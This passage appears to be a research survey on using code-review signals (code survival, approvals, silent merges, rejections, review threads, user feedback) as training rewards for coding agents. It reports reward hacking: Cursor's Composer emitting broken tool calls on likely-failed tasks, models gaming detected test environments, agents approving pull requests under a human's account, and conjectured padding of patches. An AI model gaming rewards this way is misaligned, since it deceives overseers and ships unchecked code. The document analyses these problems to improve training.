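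| How the attempt was chosen | Tasks solved, out of 148 |
|---|---|
| At random | 57.9% |
| Critic trained only on SWE-Gym | 45.6% |
| Merge label, no features | 57.1% |
| Code survival, no features | 63.6% |
| Merge label and features | 72.1% |
| Code survival (full survival only) and features | 73.8% |

The features mattered more than the choice of label. The survival critic beat the merge critic by 1.7 points (two or three tasks) with the features and by 6.5 points (about ten tasks) without them. This is better evidence for the survival label than the AUCs are, but the paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so chance could account for some of the difference.

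The gain is also smaller over the whole benchmark of 500 tasks, because the critic can't change the result on the other 352. The best critic would raise the overall success rate by about 5 points, from roughly 73% to 78%.

The critic trained only on SWE-Gym did worse than random at choosing between attempts, even though its AUC on SWE-bench was 0.59. This is possible because AUC also compares attempts at different tasks. A critic can get a fairly good AUC by giving higher scores to attempts at easy tasks, which doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same task.

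A similar worry applies to the best critic, which may have partly learned to recognise the stronger model's work. When it chose among four attempts by the same model, it beat random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. When it chose among eight attempts from both models, the gain was 15.9 points. The extra attempts don't explain the difference, since the critic did nearly as well with four mixed attempts. Recognising the stronger model's work would be useful for a company that runs several models, but much less so in reinforcement learning, where the attempts usually come from one model.

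Wang and colleagues also had the critic accept the first attempt that scored above 0.5. They report a gain of 17.7 points over random choice, with an average of 1.35 attempts. That result is hard to interpret because the SWE-Gym critic gained 12.9 points in the same test, even though it was worse than random at choosing among eight attempts.

### Fine-tuning on code that survived

The most direct test of survival as a training signal was to fine-tune a coding agent on it. The researchers selected three sets of 3,673 segments, trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on each, and ran the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified:

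| Training segments | Tasks solved, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 233 (46.6%) |
| Chosen at random | 231 (46.2%) |
| Highest scores from the critic | 239 (47.8%) |
| Every line survived | 252 (50.4%) |

The model trained on segments whose code fully survived solved 19 more tasks than the base model. Training on randomly selected segments gave no improvement, so the choice of segments matters.

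But the researchers didn't compare filtering by code survival with filtering by merge label, which might have worked just as well. They probably had enough data to do so. About three quarters of the test segments with a merge label came from merged pull requests. If that share holds across the whole dataset, it contains roughly 7,300 such segments.

The random set is also a weak control. Every segment with a survival label had led to a commit in a pull request, while the random segments came from all kinds of conversations, presumably including many where the user only asked a question. The gain could therefore come from training on finished coding work rather than from selecting code that survived. Comparing fully surviving segments with partly surviving ones would have separated these two explanations.

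The critic's selections yielded only six more solved tasks than the base model, which could easily be chance. The critic was meant to make use of the 96% of segments without a survival label, but on this evidence its scores are a poor substitute for real outcomes.

### Much agent code never reaches a commit

Wang and colleagues measure code survival from the commit onward. If a user deletes the agent's code before the commit, the segment gets no survival label, so the training data leaves out some of the clearest failures.

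*SWE-chat*, the collection of coding sessions mentioned earlier, covers this stage. Its researchers replayed every edit an agent made and checked which lines reached the commit. They calculated two rates:

coding efficiency = committed agent lines / all lines the agent wrote

survival rate = committed agent lines / agent lines left after its own rewrites

Suppose an agent writes 60 lines and replaces 10 of them itself, and the user commits 40 of the remaining 50. Coding efficiency is then 67% (40 of 60) and the survival rate is 80% (40 of 50). In the September 2026 data, coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate was 65.4%. People deleted about 30% of the code the agents wrote, which accounted for most of the loss.

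Coding efficiency was 44.3% in the first data release in April. The increase since then could be due to better agents, the growth from 205 to 707 projects, or the change in the mix of agents.

These figures are probably too high, because the dataset excludes sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely. But deleted code does seem to be lost, since in a manual check of 100 deletions, the code didn't reappear in the commit in any form in 92 cases.

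More code survived in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote over 99% of the committed lines: coding efficiency was 65.0%, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents both contributed. But a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in the shared ones. The tasks may have differed, and scanners raise false alarms. Still, the researchers acknowledge that more vibe-coded work may survive because users check it less carefully. If so, rewarding survival would favour code that users had checked less carefully.

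### Bad code can last and good code can disappear

A survival score calculated at the merge gives full credit to buggy code if reviewers miss the bug. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Firecrawl, a popular web-scraping tool. Devin passed an undefined variable, `cache`, to a function, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. The maintainer took 42 days to fix the bug.

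Many problems would remain in the code even if a trainer waited a few months before measuring survival. Liu and colleagues tracked 464,900 problems that AI-written commits had introduced, and 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. Among problems more than nine months old, the share was 22.8%. Most of the problems were minor, such as unused variables, and about 14% of those in a hand-checked sample weren't real. Some were more serious. For example, in December 2024 Devin wrote a web request with no time limit, which can leave a program waiting forever if the server doesn't respond, and the request was still there when the researchers checked.

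Code can also last because nobody has a reason to open the file. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tried to predict which files changed by agents would be modified again after the merge. A model given the code had an AUC of 0.70. A simpler one given only the file's size and its number of recent changes reached 0.78, so how long code lasts depends a lot on which file it is in.

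Good code disappears for many of the same reasons that people edit agents' pull requests before merging them. In a follow-up study, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) estimated that only about one in four of the commits that later modified agents' code fixed a defect, about the same share as for human code. Of the edits that changed a line's content, 18.8% changed only spacing. One commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines to pass a project's automated checks, and a simple count of surviving lines would exclude all 128.

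Better tracking can solve some of this. When Rahman and colleagues followed code by line number, only 35.9% of the modifications they checked by hand were real. The rest were mostly moved lines or renamed files. A method that followed each line through moves and renames was right 98.7% of the time.

Counting lines also gives huge patches too much influence. One pull request contained 41.7% of all the Devin lines in the study, and hardly any of those lines were changed afterwards. Devin's code seemed about 10% less likely than human code to be modified at any given time with that pull request included, and about 40% more likely without it, though neither difference was statistically significant.

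An agent trained to maximise code survival could raise its score by padding its patches. If the upload agent had added 40 harmless comment lines that the maintainer didn't delete, its score would have risen from 0.75 to 0.875, even though its code still contained the endless retry.

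## Approvals, silence and closed threads as labels

Code survival gives a line full credit if nobody removes it before the merge, even if nobody read it. Other events in a pull request's history have a similar problem. A trainer can easily turn each one into a label, but each can happen for several reasons:

| Event | What may have happened | Wrong label it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The reviewer tested the code, skimmed it, or approved it on condition of a later fix | "Good" for code the reviewer wanted changed |
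| Approval without a comment | The reviewer found no faults, or clicked without reading | "Flawless" for unread code |
| No review at all | Nobody looked, or somebody read the code and left no trace | "Flawless" for unread code, or "unchecked" for checked code |
| Resolved thread | The author fixed the problem, argued against it, postponed it or just closed the thread | "Fixed" for a bug that is still there |
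| Outdated comment | The author fixed the line, reformatted it or changed it for another reason | "Fixed" for a bug that is still there |
| Closure without merging | The code was wrong, or somebody else solved the problem first | "Bad" for code that works |

### What an approval proves

A GitHub approval records the account, the time and the approved commit. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, compared these records with saved agent sessions at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. Between October 3 and 16, 2026, the company merged 263 pull requests into its main branch, not counting automatic dependency updates. All had an approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. In some of these sessions the agent was passing on Manji's decision and in others it made its own, but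 nobody recorded which.

Human approvals can also be misleading. One engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the team merged the pull requests without the fix. A trainer who used approvals as labels would mark this code as good, even though the reviewer had pointed out a fault.

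An approval also applies to only one version of the code. From September 28 to October 16, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals at the company because the code had since changed. Reviewers usually approved the new version, but they didn't always check it carefully again. The same engineer said approving again took "close to zero effort" when an update had left the patch unchanged.

The company has only three engineers, including Manji, so its 27% is not a general rate. Nobody could calculate such a rate for public projects from GitHub's data alone, because approvals by agents look the same as other approvals.

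### Most agents' pull requests have no recorded human review

Duma and colleagues report that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review by humans or AI, 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, and 15.9% had some human participation. In their study of follow-up fixes, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite the 61.4% as the share with no recorded human review, which leaves out the pull requests reviewed only by AI agents.

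So about 84% of the pull requests had no recorded human review. Even the other 16% may not all have been properly checked, because Duma and colleagues count remarks like "lgtm" (looks good to me) and instructions to an agent as human participation. But they also class every pull request without comments as unreviewed, so one that a maintainer read in full and approved silently counts the same as one that no maintainer opened.

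People's pull requests go without human review about as often as agents' do. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's.

### Why unread and flawless work look alike

Suppose the agent's upload code retried forever and the maintainer had merged it without reading it. The history would contain one commit, no comments and a merge. It would contain the same things if the agent had capped the number of retries and the maintainer had checked every line.

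This makes it hard to interpret how often agents' work is merged unchanged. Watanabe and colleagues found that 261 of 475 merged Claude Code pull requests (54.9%) contained a single commit, compared with 58.5% of human ones. They suggest this shows a basic level of trust in the agent's code, but it could equally show a lack of checking. Some of the 261 may also have been changed before merging, since a developer can rewrite the agent's commit without adding another.

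*Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) examines documentation-related pull requests. In 41 of the 119 files that a person had edited after an agent (34.5%), the person deleted nothing. We know these people opened the file, which we don't know for most silent merges. But they may have added a paragraph at the end without reading the agent's text, or corrected the agent by adding a missing warning. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine additions or review discussions.

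How much silence tells a trainer depends on how many patches people read. Let *q* be the share of patches with a fault, *s* the chance that somebody reads a patch properly, and *d* the chance that a reader notices a fault and comments on it. If reviewers never comment on good patches, then

P(fault | silence) = q(1 − sd) / (1 − qsd)

Suppose 20% of patches have a fault and readers catch 60% of the faults in the patches they read. If people read every patch, only 9% of the patches that get no comments are faulty, so silence is fairly good evidence of quality. If they read only 16% of patches, about 18% of those without comments are faulty, which is barely better than the 20% rate among all patches. The trainer can't look up *s*, the share of patches people read, because people who read a patch without commenting leave no trace.

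### What a rejection proves

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* examines 353 rejected pull requests by agents and is the source of the other figure that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite. The agent clearly failed in 126 of them (35.7%), for example because a test failed or a reviewer said the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) were closed for reasons like duplication or inactivity. The remaining 117 (33.1%) had no visible explanation, and the paper recommends excluding such cases or treating them separately.

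Some of those 227 other patches were probably bad too, but their rejection isn't evidence that they were. Rejection labels would also penalize Devin more often than Codex for reasons unrelated to its code, because workflow reasons accounted for 45.1% of Devin's rejections and 16.8% of Codex's.

*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) found something similar in 326 bug fixes that projects had closed without merging. Failing tests, wrong or incomplete fixes, and build or deployment failures account for 126 of them (38.7%). The most common single cause, at 22.1%, was that another pull request had solved the problem. That other pull request may simply have been merged first, so pairing the two and labeling the merged one as better could be wrong.

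Only 4.0% of the closures in this sample had no explanation. The samples differ, but the share may be low partly because Alam and colleagues followed links to related issues and pull requests. A trainer could recover some missing reasons by following such links.

### Closed threads and open ones

Projects can block a merge until every review thread is resolved (GitHub, *New tools to discover and resolve pull request conversations now generally available*, 2021). This stops people from overlooking comments, but it also gives anyone in a hurry a reason to close threads. The pull request's author and anyone with write access can resolve a thread (GitHub, *Update conversation resolution permissions*, 2018). A thread can also be closed before the requested work is done, since GitHub suggests moving out-of-scope requests to a separate issue.

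Open threads are no more reliable as labels than closed ones. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) read 470 unresolved threads that AI reviewers had started and somebody had replied to. In 114 (24%), the developer had accepted the suggestion or fixed the problem without closing the thread. In another 67, the comment was wrong. The replies let them tell these cases apart, but only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had one.

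### One review comment over five revisions

Alenezi, in the October 2026 paper with the quantity example, tests how often a rule declares a problem solved while it is still there. In that example, the function `parse_quantity`, which should accept only positive numbers, goes through four revisions after the reviewer's comment about −3. The last three columns show what different rules conclude at each one:

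| Revision | Change | True state | Has the commented line changed? | Does −3 fail, as it should? | Do −3, 0 and 7 all behave correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | None yet | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| r1 | Reformatting only | Present | Fixed | Present | Present |
| r2 | Rejects negatives but accepts zero | Present | Fixed | Fixed | Present |
| r3 | A helper function rejects both | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
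| r4 | A change to the helper lets zero through again | Present | Fixed | Fixed | Present |

To decide the true state, Alenezi gives each problem a hidden set of six or seven tests. These include inputs that the code should still accept, such as 7, so that a function which rejects everything doesn't count as a repair. The definition is:

- *undetermined* if any test can't run, for example because someone renamed the function
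- *fixed* if every test passes
- *present* otherwise

The definition applies to one revision at a time. This is useful for training because r3 is a good answer to the reviewer's comment, even though the fault returns in r4. A trainer who looked only at the final code would pair the comment with a version that doesn't solve the problem.

### How often the rules were wrong

Alenezi built 441 revision histories from 12 kinds of defect in small Python programs. Scripts chose the order of the changes, such as a partial fix followed by a full one. The main measure is

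false-resolution rate = present states that the rule calls fixed / all present states

| Rule | False-resolution rate | Returning faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| The commented line has changed | 0.73 | 5% |
| The reviewer's example passes | 0.37 | 45% |
| Three tests pass once, then no more testing | 0.30 | 0% |
| Three tests pass, with retesting after relevant changes | 0.11 | 80% |

The rule based on changed lines wrongly labeled 460 of 631 present states (72.9%) as fixed. It also labeled 41 fixed states as present, because the repair had added code around the commented line without changing the line itself.

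All the histories were synthetic, so the 72.9% is not an error rate for GitHub. Nearly a third of the present states came from purely cosmetic edits, and the rule got every one of those wrong. It was right whenever nobody had touched the code. If the scripts had produced another 631 untouched states, the same rule would have had half the error rate. Alenezi's rule also never reverses its decision and doesn't reproduce how GitHub marks comments as outdated.

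The result is still a useful warning because researchers build training data with similar rules. In the CodeReviewer dataset, for instance, a reformatted line would count as a response to the comment.

Executable tests did much better, but the 0.11 figure depends on having good tests. Alenezi drew them from the same hidden set that defined the true state. The 13% mentioned earlier, for tests based on the review comment, comes from a comparison with a separately written set and has a wide margin of error (0% to 26%).

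Some of the remaining errors came from the comments themselves. AI agents wrote the separate set without seeing the original, and the two sets gave different results for 92 of 1,284 states. One difference depended on whether a retry function has to stop after a permanent error, which the comment didn't make clear. More tests won't settle a question like that, because only the reviewer knows what they meant.

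REVAL, the retesting method, stores each result with the revision and a list of the code that the tests used, including helper functions and settings. It runs the tests again only when some of that code changes. If the list is complete and the tests always give the same result on the same code, its conclusions must match those from testing every revision. They matched in all 6,420 comparisons, with 34% fewer test runs. REVAL was slower on these tiny programs because tracking the code took longer than running the tests, but it would probably be faster with real test suites.

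### What a trainer can do

The safest choice is to leave silence unlabelled. A silent merge then counts as neither good nor bad, though the model can still imitate the code, as Alibaba's Qwen team did with neutral responses. This leaves far fewer labels. In the data from Duma and colleagues, only the 16% of pull requests with human participation would remain, and those aren't typical. In the sample of merged pull requests from *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, reviewers gave feedback or added commits on 29 of Copilot's 49 but only 1 of Codex's 167. The labels would therefore provide a lot of information about Copilot's mistakes and almost none about Codex's.

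A trainer could instead weight each label by the evidence that somebody examined the code. A review from someone who reports running the patch on real data would count for more than a bare approval. Both engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews mattered most when they tested the code against something outside the patch.

Scrutiny is hard to measure. A written review isn't enough to show it, because one of these engineers approved eight related pull requests in ten minutes, each with a review of at least 459 characters, and agents draft some of the company's reviews. The number of comments is also a poor guide. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within the same project, pull requests with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a follow-up fix. Reviewers probably comment more on patches that already have problems, so a trainer who gave the most credit to heavily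 discussed merges would often reward worse code.

The strictest option is to require a check tied to a particular revision. Manji wrote a script that does this for approvals. It confirms that the approval is for the final commit and that the required test passed on that commit before the merge. The script needed only about a thousand requests to GitHub for 786 pull requests. This check would remove approvals of outdated code, but all 71 merges that relied on an agent's approval passed it.

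Checking whether the author has fixed a reviewer's complaint takes much more work. Somebody has to write a test for each comment and get the project running at the right revision. Many comments about design or readability can't be turned into tests of behaviour, so the labels would favour bugs over reviewers' other concerns. The method also needs a comment, which rules out the 61% of agents' pull requests that have no recorded review.

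## Project conventions and disagreement among reviewers

A reviewer's comment can lead to a real fix and still be right only for one project. Suppose an agent has to write an upload function and chooses between a bare `return send(file)` and this version:

```python
def upload(file):
    for attempt in range(5):
        try:
            return send(file)
        except ConnectionError:
            sleep(2 ** attempt)
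    raise UploadFailed(file)
```

Reviewers in different projects can rightly ask for opposite changes to the same kind of code. In a command-line tool where nothing else retries, an agent submits an upload function without a retry loop, and the reviewer asks for one. In another project, uploads run through a job queue that tries every failing job five times. There the agent submits a function that makes five attempts itself, and the reviewer asks it to remove the loop, which would send a dead server 25 requests instead of 5.

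If the training examples leave out the job queue, the same request has two opposite answers. Say 70% of the examples come from projects that need the loop. A model trained by imitation learns to write the loop about 70% of the time, whatever the project. If it always picks its most likely answer, it gets the other 30% wrong. In preference training with DPO, the average loss is

−0.7 log σ(βm) − 0.3 log σ(−βm)

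where *m* is the margin in favour of the loop. The loss is lowest at σ(βm) = 0.7, which means a margin of about 8.5 if β is 0.1. With an even split the best margin is 0, so the two sets of corrections cancel out. More examples of the same kind won't help, because the model still can't see which project it is working on.

Two other situations also leave a record of a comment followed by an edit. A reviewer may want `attempt` shortened to `n`, although nobody else on the project cares. Or two reviewers may disagree about whether the code should also retry after a "permission denied" error. One says a retry will never succeed, and the other says administrators often fix permissions within minutes. This second dispute is about correctness, and facts about the system could settle it.

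### From 3,579 review threads to 544 rules

In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) describe Kleene, a tool they built at GA technologies, a Japanese real-estate technology company. Kleene reviews a developer's changes before the pull request, and one of its reviewing models uses project rules that the company has extracted from earlier human review comments.

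A language model does nearly all of the extraction. It first screens out threads that are too specific, not valuable enough or already covered. The system then runs a *reproduction test*, in which a model reviews the original code change up to three times without seeing the human comment. If the model makes the same point, the system drops the thread because no rule is needed. Otherwise, a model drafts a rule and checks it on the original change and on an invented example. It makes the rule more specific if the first check fails and more general if the second fails.

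| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Human review threads collected | 3,579 |
| Passed the first filter | 2,230 |
| Passed the second screening | 961 |
| Model never made the same point | 627 |
| Led to a draft rule | 567 |
| Rules deployed | 544 |
| Rules with at least one chance to run in the 65-day study | 464 |
| Named by the model as the reason for a comment | 259 |
| Behind a comment that the model didn't withhold | 195 |
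| Behind a comment with a recorded code change | 94 |

(The early records are incomplete, so the first few stages don't always count the same threads. The company ran 974 reproduction tests, for example.)

The reproduction test is a clever way to find out what a general model doesn't already know. In 36% of the tests, the model made the reviewer's point without help, so those comments probably contained little that was specific to the company. But the comments that no model reproduces will include personal tastes and mistakes as well as project rules, and the pipeline doesn't require a second reviewer to have asked for the same thing. Of 12 rules that the researchers traced in detail, 8 came from a single thread. Another rule came from one sentence asking a colleague to write out "opportunity" instead of abbreviating it, which could be a company convention or one person's preference.

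Some rules do seem useful to people other than the original reviewer. The researchers found 180 links between an old thread and a later code change, where the change followed a comment based on the thread's rule. In 91 of them, the change came from an account that had taken no part in the original pull request or its discussion. Kleene had prompted those developers, though, so this is weaker evidence of a shared convention than several people asking for the same thing independently.

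### Which rules failed in use

The largest loss was the 205 of 464 rules that the model never named, although the median rule had 27 chances. Kleene doesn't record which rules the model opened, so we can't tell whether these rules were irrelevant to the code or the model overlooked them. Fifty rules accounted for 62.5% of all the times the model named one.

The researchers tested whether features such as length and the presence of a code example could predict which rules would be useful. Keeping the half that scored best would have retained 53.8% of the rules that later produced a visible comment, compared with 49.2% for a random half, a difference that could be chance. They also had a model and a person label how general each rule was, along with three similar properties, but agreement between the two was low, with kappa never above 0.35. It seems hard to tell from a rule's text how widely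 it should apply.

How often the model names a rule isn't a good measure of success either. The researchers read 79 further comments that named the 12 traced rules, and 45 of them contained no request for a change. In 27 of those 45, the model wrote that the rule applied, but that the change could wait or the code already met the rule's aim.

The rules also contain a lot that no reviewer wrote. Later comments relied on 56 separate clauses from the 12 rules. Only 2 were explicit in the original threads, 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had said, and the researchers could find no source for the other 16. In one thread, a reviewer suggested a minimum and maximum for the number of IDs in a request. The extracted rule added an explanation about work that grows with each item. Two months later, the model used that explanation in a comment criticizing an error notification inside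 a loop. The developer may have welcomed the advice, but it came mostly from the model.

Asada and colleagues then tested how much the rewriting contributed. They gave a model either no guidance, the original review thread or the extracted rule, and had it review 20 constructed code changes. Ten contained a problem it should report, and in five others an exception to the rule applied:

| Guidance | Problems fully reported, out of 10 | Wrong demands despite an exception, out of 5 |
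|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Original thread | 8 | 4 |
| Extracted rule | 10 | 2 |

The original comments provided most of the benefit. They may also have made the model overapply the reviewer's point, perhaps because people rarely list exceptions in a review comment. But the test used only five rules, so the differences between the thread and the rule could be due to chance.

### How often reviewers disagree

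*Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49,694 reviews from the open-source projects OpenStack and Qt, where reviewers give patches positive or negative scores. Of the patches with more than one score, 15% to 37% had both positive and negative scores. The projects eventually merged an average of 71% of patches whose positive and negative scores were equally strong.

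A merge label often doesn't show that a reviewer objected, although the author may have revised the patch to meet the objection. A rejection label can be just as uninformative. In one Qt review, the first reviewer approved a patch and another blocked it because it didn't cover enough. The reviewers argued for five days without agreeing, and the author abandoned the patch a month later. A model trained on that outcome would learn that the patch failed, but not that the reviewers disagreed about its scope.

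A maintainer might not approve every patch their own project has accepted. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review patches without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The patches included 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small problems. Standards may also have changed since the original merges. Still, a reward based on these verdicts would have penalised about a third of the patches that had once passed review.

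The maintainers also reviewed 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Even after adjusting for the 68%, METR found that the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed. They gave three main reasons:

- The patch didn't properly solve the problem, or it had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was too wordy or ignored the project's standards.

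The first two show that reviewers catch errors the tests miss. The last combines project rules with personal taste, so even this fairly careful form doesn't separate them. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones would presumably do better. Much of the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 consisted of patches that now passed the tests but had poor code quality. As agents make fewer outright errors, conventions and taste could account for a larger share of the remaining refusals.

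The maintainers had no automated checks and ignored missing tests, so a normal review might have asked for more. On the other hand, the agents didn't get the chance to revise their work that human authors usually have.

People agree much better when they label comments using shared written definitions. As in the work by Liu and colleagues, discussion helped the two annotators who rated review comments for Lin. Their kappa on two measures rose from below 0.7 to above 0.8. In *Understanding Practitioners' Expectations on Clear Code Review Comments* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues reached 0.87 on 2,438 comments, but they were judging clarity rather than usefulness. Developers hold more varied views on usefulness. According to *Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments* (2023), open-source developers in one study most valued comments about what the code does, but differed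 on praise, documentation and design discussion. High agreement between two trained annotators doesn't mean that a project's reviewers would agree.

### The author's identity changes the review

Reviewers may also react to the person who submitted the code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, studied more than two million reviews at Google from the first half of 2019. They define pushback as unnecessary conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change, and they estimated it from the number of review rounds and the time reviewers and authors spent.

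The odds of high pushback were 1.21 times as high for women as for men. Relative to the odds for white authors, the odds were 1.54 times as high for Black authors, 1.42 times as high for Asian authors and 1.15 times as high for Hispanic or Latino authors. The odds for authors aged 60 or over were more than three times those for authors under 25. The model accounted for seniority, time at Google and the size of the change, but not for the quality of the code. Some authors may also have needed longer discussions because English wasn't their first language. The study therefore doesn't prove that bias caused the differences.

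In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. Randomly assigned labels described the author as junior or senior, and as having used AI or not. Engineers rated the same code as worse, less readable and less secure when the author was labelled junior. They left about as many comments either way, so seniority may bias ratings more than comment counts.

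The AI label had no detectable effect, although earlier studies found a penalty for using AI. In one that Butler and colleagues cite, reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code. Some participants may have missed the label, which was in the commit message. The label also described a human author who had used AI, so the result may not apply to pull requests opened by an agent.

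These biases could still affect an agent's training. Codex's commits appear under the developer's login, so a reviewer may judge the agent's code by that developer's seniority. A trainer who bases penalties on review rounds or ratings would then penalise the agent for whose account it used.

### Teaching the model or writing the rules down

A trainer can help the model tell the two upload projects apart by adding project information to each training example. The project's name would work for projects in the training data but not for new ones. The job queue's settings or some existing upload code would be better, and current agents can often find these themselves. Adding the reviewer's name could help the model attribute the request for `n` to one person's taste. But the trainer would then have to decide whose taste the agent should follow, and the model could also learn that reviewer's biases.

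Another option is an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained for one project while the main model stays fixed. But a single project produces little training data. GA technologies collected about 190 threads per repository from two and a half years of reviews, and most didn't lead to a rule. The company would also have to retrain each adapter whenever the project changed its conventions or the company switched to a new model. Google had far more data for its customised Gemini, but one model for a whole company can still mix up the habits of different teams. No published study seems to compare adapters with written rules for review comments.

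Written rules are much easier to inspect and change. Many projects already keep them in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load at the start of a session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked how often agents follow them. They used a model to extract instructions from 621 versions of these files and to write a script that checks each one. They could test 2,053 instructions against agents' real commits:

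- Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit.
- They followed 37.3% in none.
- They followed the other 8.3% some of the time.

The average compliance rate was 59.8%. It was higher for instructions about how to write the code (63.6%) than for those about testing (49.2%).

These figures are rough. Half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and 26.3% had only one, so their scores could only be 0% or 100%. When a researcher read 94 of the scripts, only 67 checked the instruction correctly. Some treated an example in the file as a strict requirement, which lowers agents' scores, while many passed a commit by default if they found nothing to check. The scripts also checked whole files instead of just the changed lines, so they could count problems in old code against an agent.

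The study also doesn't show how often agents would have done the same thing without the file. Voria and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which files written by developers slightly raised the share of issues that agents solved, while files written by a language model slightly lowered it. The files also raised costs by about 20%. These results are a reason to be careful with automatically extracted rules, although Kleene's rules differ in that they guide a reviewer and load only when they seem relevant.

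Training and written rules can work together. Suppose the team has written in the second upload project's file that the job queue handles retries, and the trainer includes that file in the example. The reviewer's deletion of the loop then shows that the agent broke an instruction, and the model can learn to follow the file without learning that retry loops are bad. This could work even if the team wrote the rule after the review, because both versions of the code would then answer the same request. For the dispute over "permission denied" errors, the team would first have to decide which reviewer was right.

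## Reward from live users at Cursor, and the risk of learning to win approval

Google, Meta and Alibaba trained mostly on records of finished work, so the model in training couldn't affect what people wrote. Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on people's reactions to its latest version. If that version does something that makes it look better without improving its code, the next round of training can reinforce that behavior within hours.

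Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described this loop in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning). Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product has since been renamed Grok Build.

### A new version every five hours

Each round of training has five steps:

1. Users work with the current version of Composer, and Cursor records how they respond.
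2. Cursor's software converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions.
5. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version to users.

The whole round takes about five hours. Speed matters because the rewards should reflect how users respond to the model being trained. Feedback on an older version may concern mistakes the current one no longer makes, and training on it raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh feedback is noisy, so each update needs a lot of it.

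Companies usually train coding agents in simulated projects instead. Simulating a computer is fairly easy, but simulating the person giving the instructions is much harder. Models can also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model sometimes detects a fake environment and tries tricks there to get a better reward.

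### What the live test measured

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5, which Cursor had released in February 2026, by giving different versions to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The announcement gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If the changes are relative, and 80% of edits persisted before, about 82% would have persisted afterwards. Similarly, if 20% of users had sent a dissatisfied message before, 19.4% would have done so afterwards. These gains are small, but they could add up for a company that can repeat them several times a day.

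Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness* how Cursor measures such outcomes. Its "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. This covers code that users delete before committing it, which the OpenHands survival score left out. Like that score, it gives full credit to code that users keep without reading.

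A language model judges the user's satisfaction from their reply. Heule and Katz treat a pasted error message as a reliable sign of failure, and a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success. Alibaba was more cautious, and its judge labelled a new request neutral. A developer who asks for code that retries failed uploads and then moves on to the login page probably hasn't checked what happens when the server is down.

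In the test, people kept slightly more of the agent's code and complained slightly less. The test didn't measure whether the code was correct, secure or easy to maintain. The shorter response time may explain some of the improvement, since developers at Google accepted more suggestions after these began to appear sooner.

### Broken tool calls on hard tasks

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

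The model learned to make broken calls even though the trainer discarded those examples. A plausible explanation is that genuine attempts at hard tasks mostly earned negative rewards, so training made them less likely. On this account, training did not penalize the discarded broken calls, so their share grew. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

Continuous training on pull requests may be open to the same kind of exploit as the broken tool calls, though this is conjecture. When a trainer works from a fixed dataset, it makes sense to leave out pull requests that closed through inactivity. Under the same rule in a live loop, the agent could learn to keep likely failures out of the data by submitting patches so large that nobody reviews them.

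### When asking beats editing

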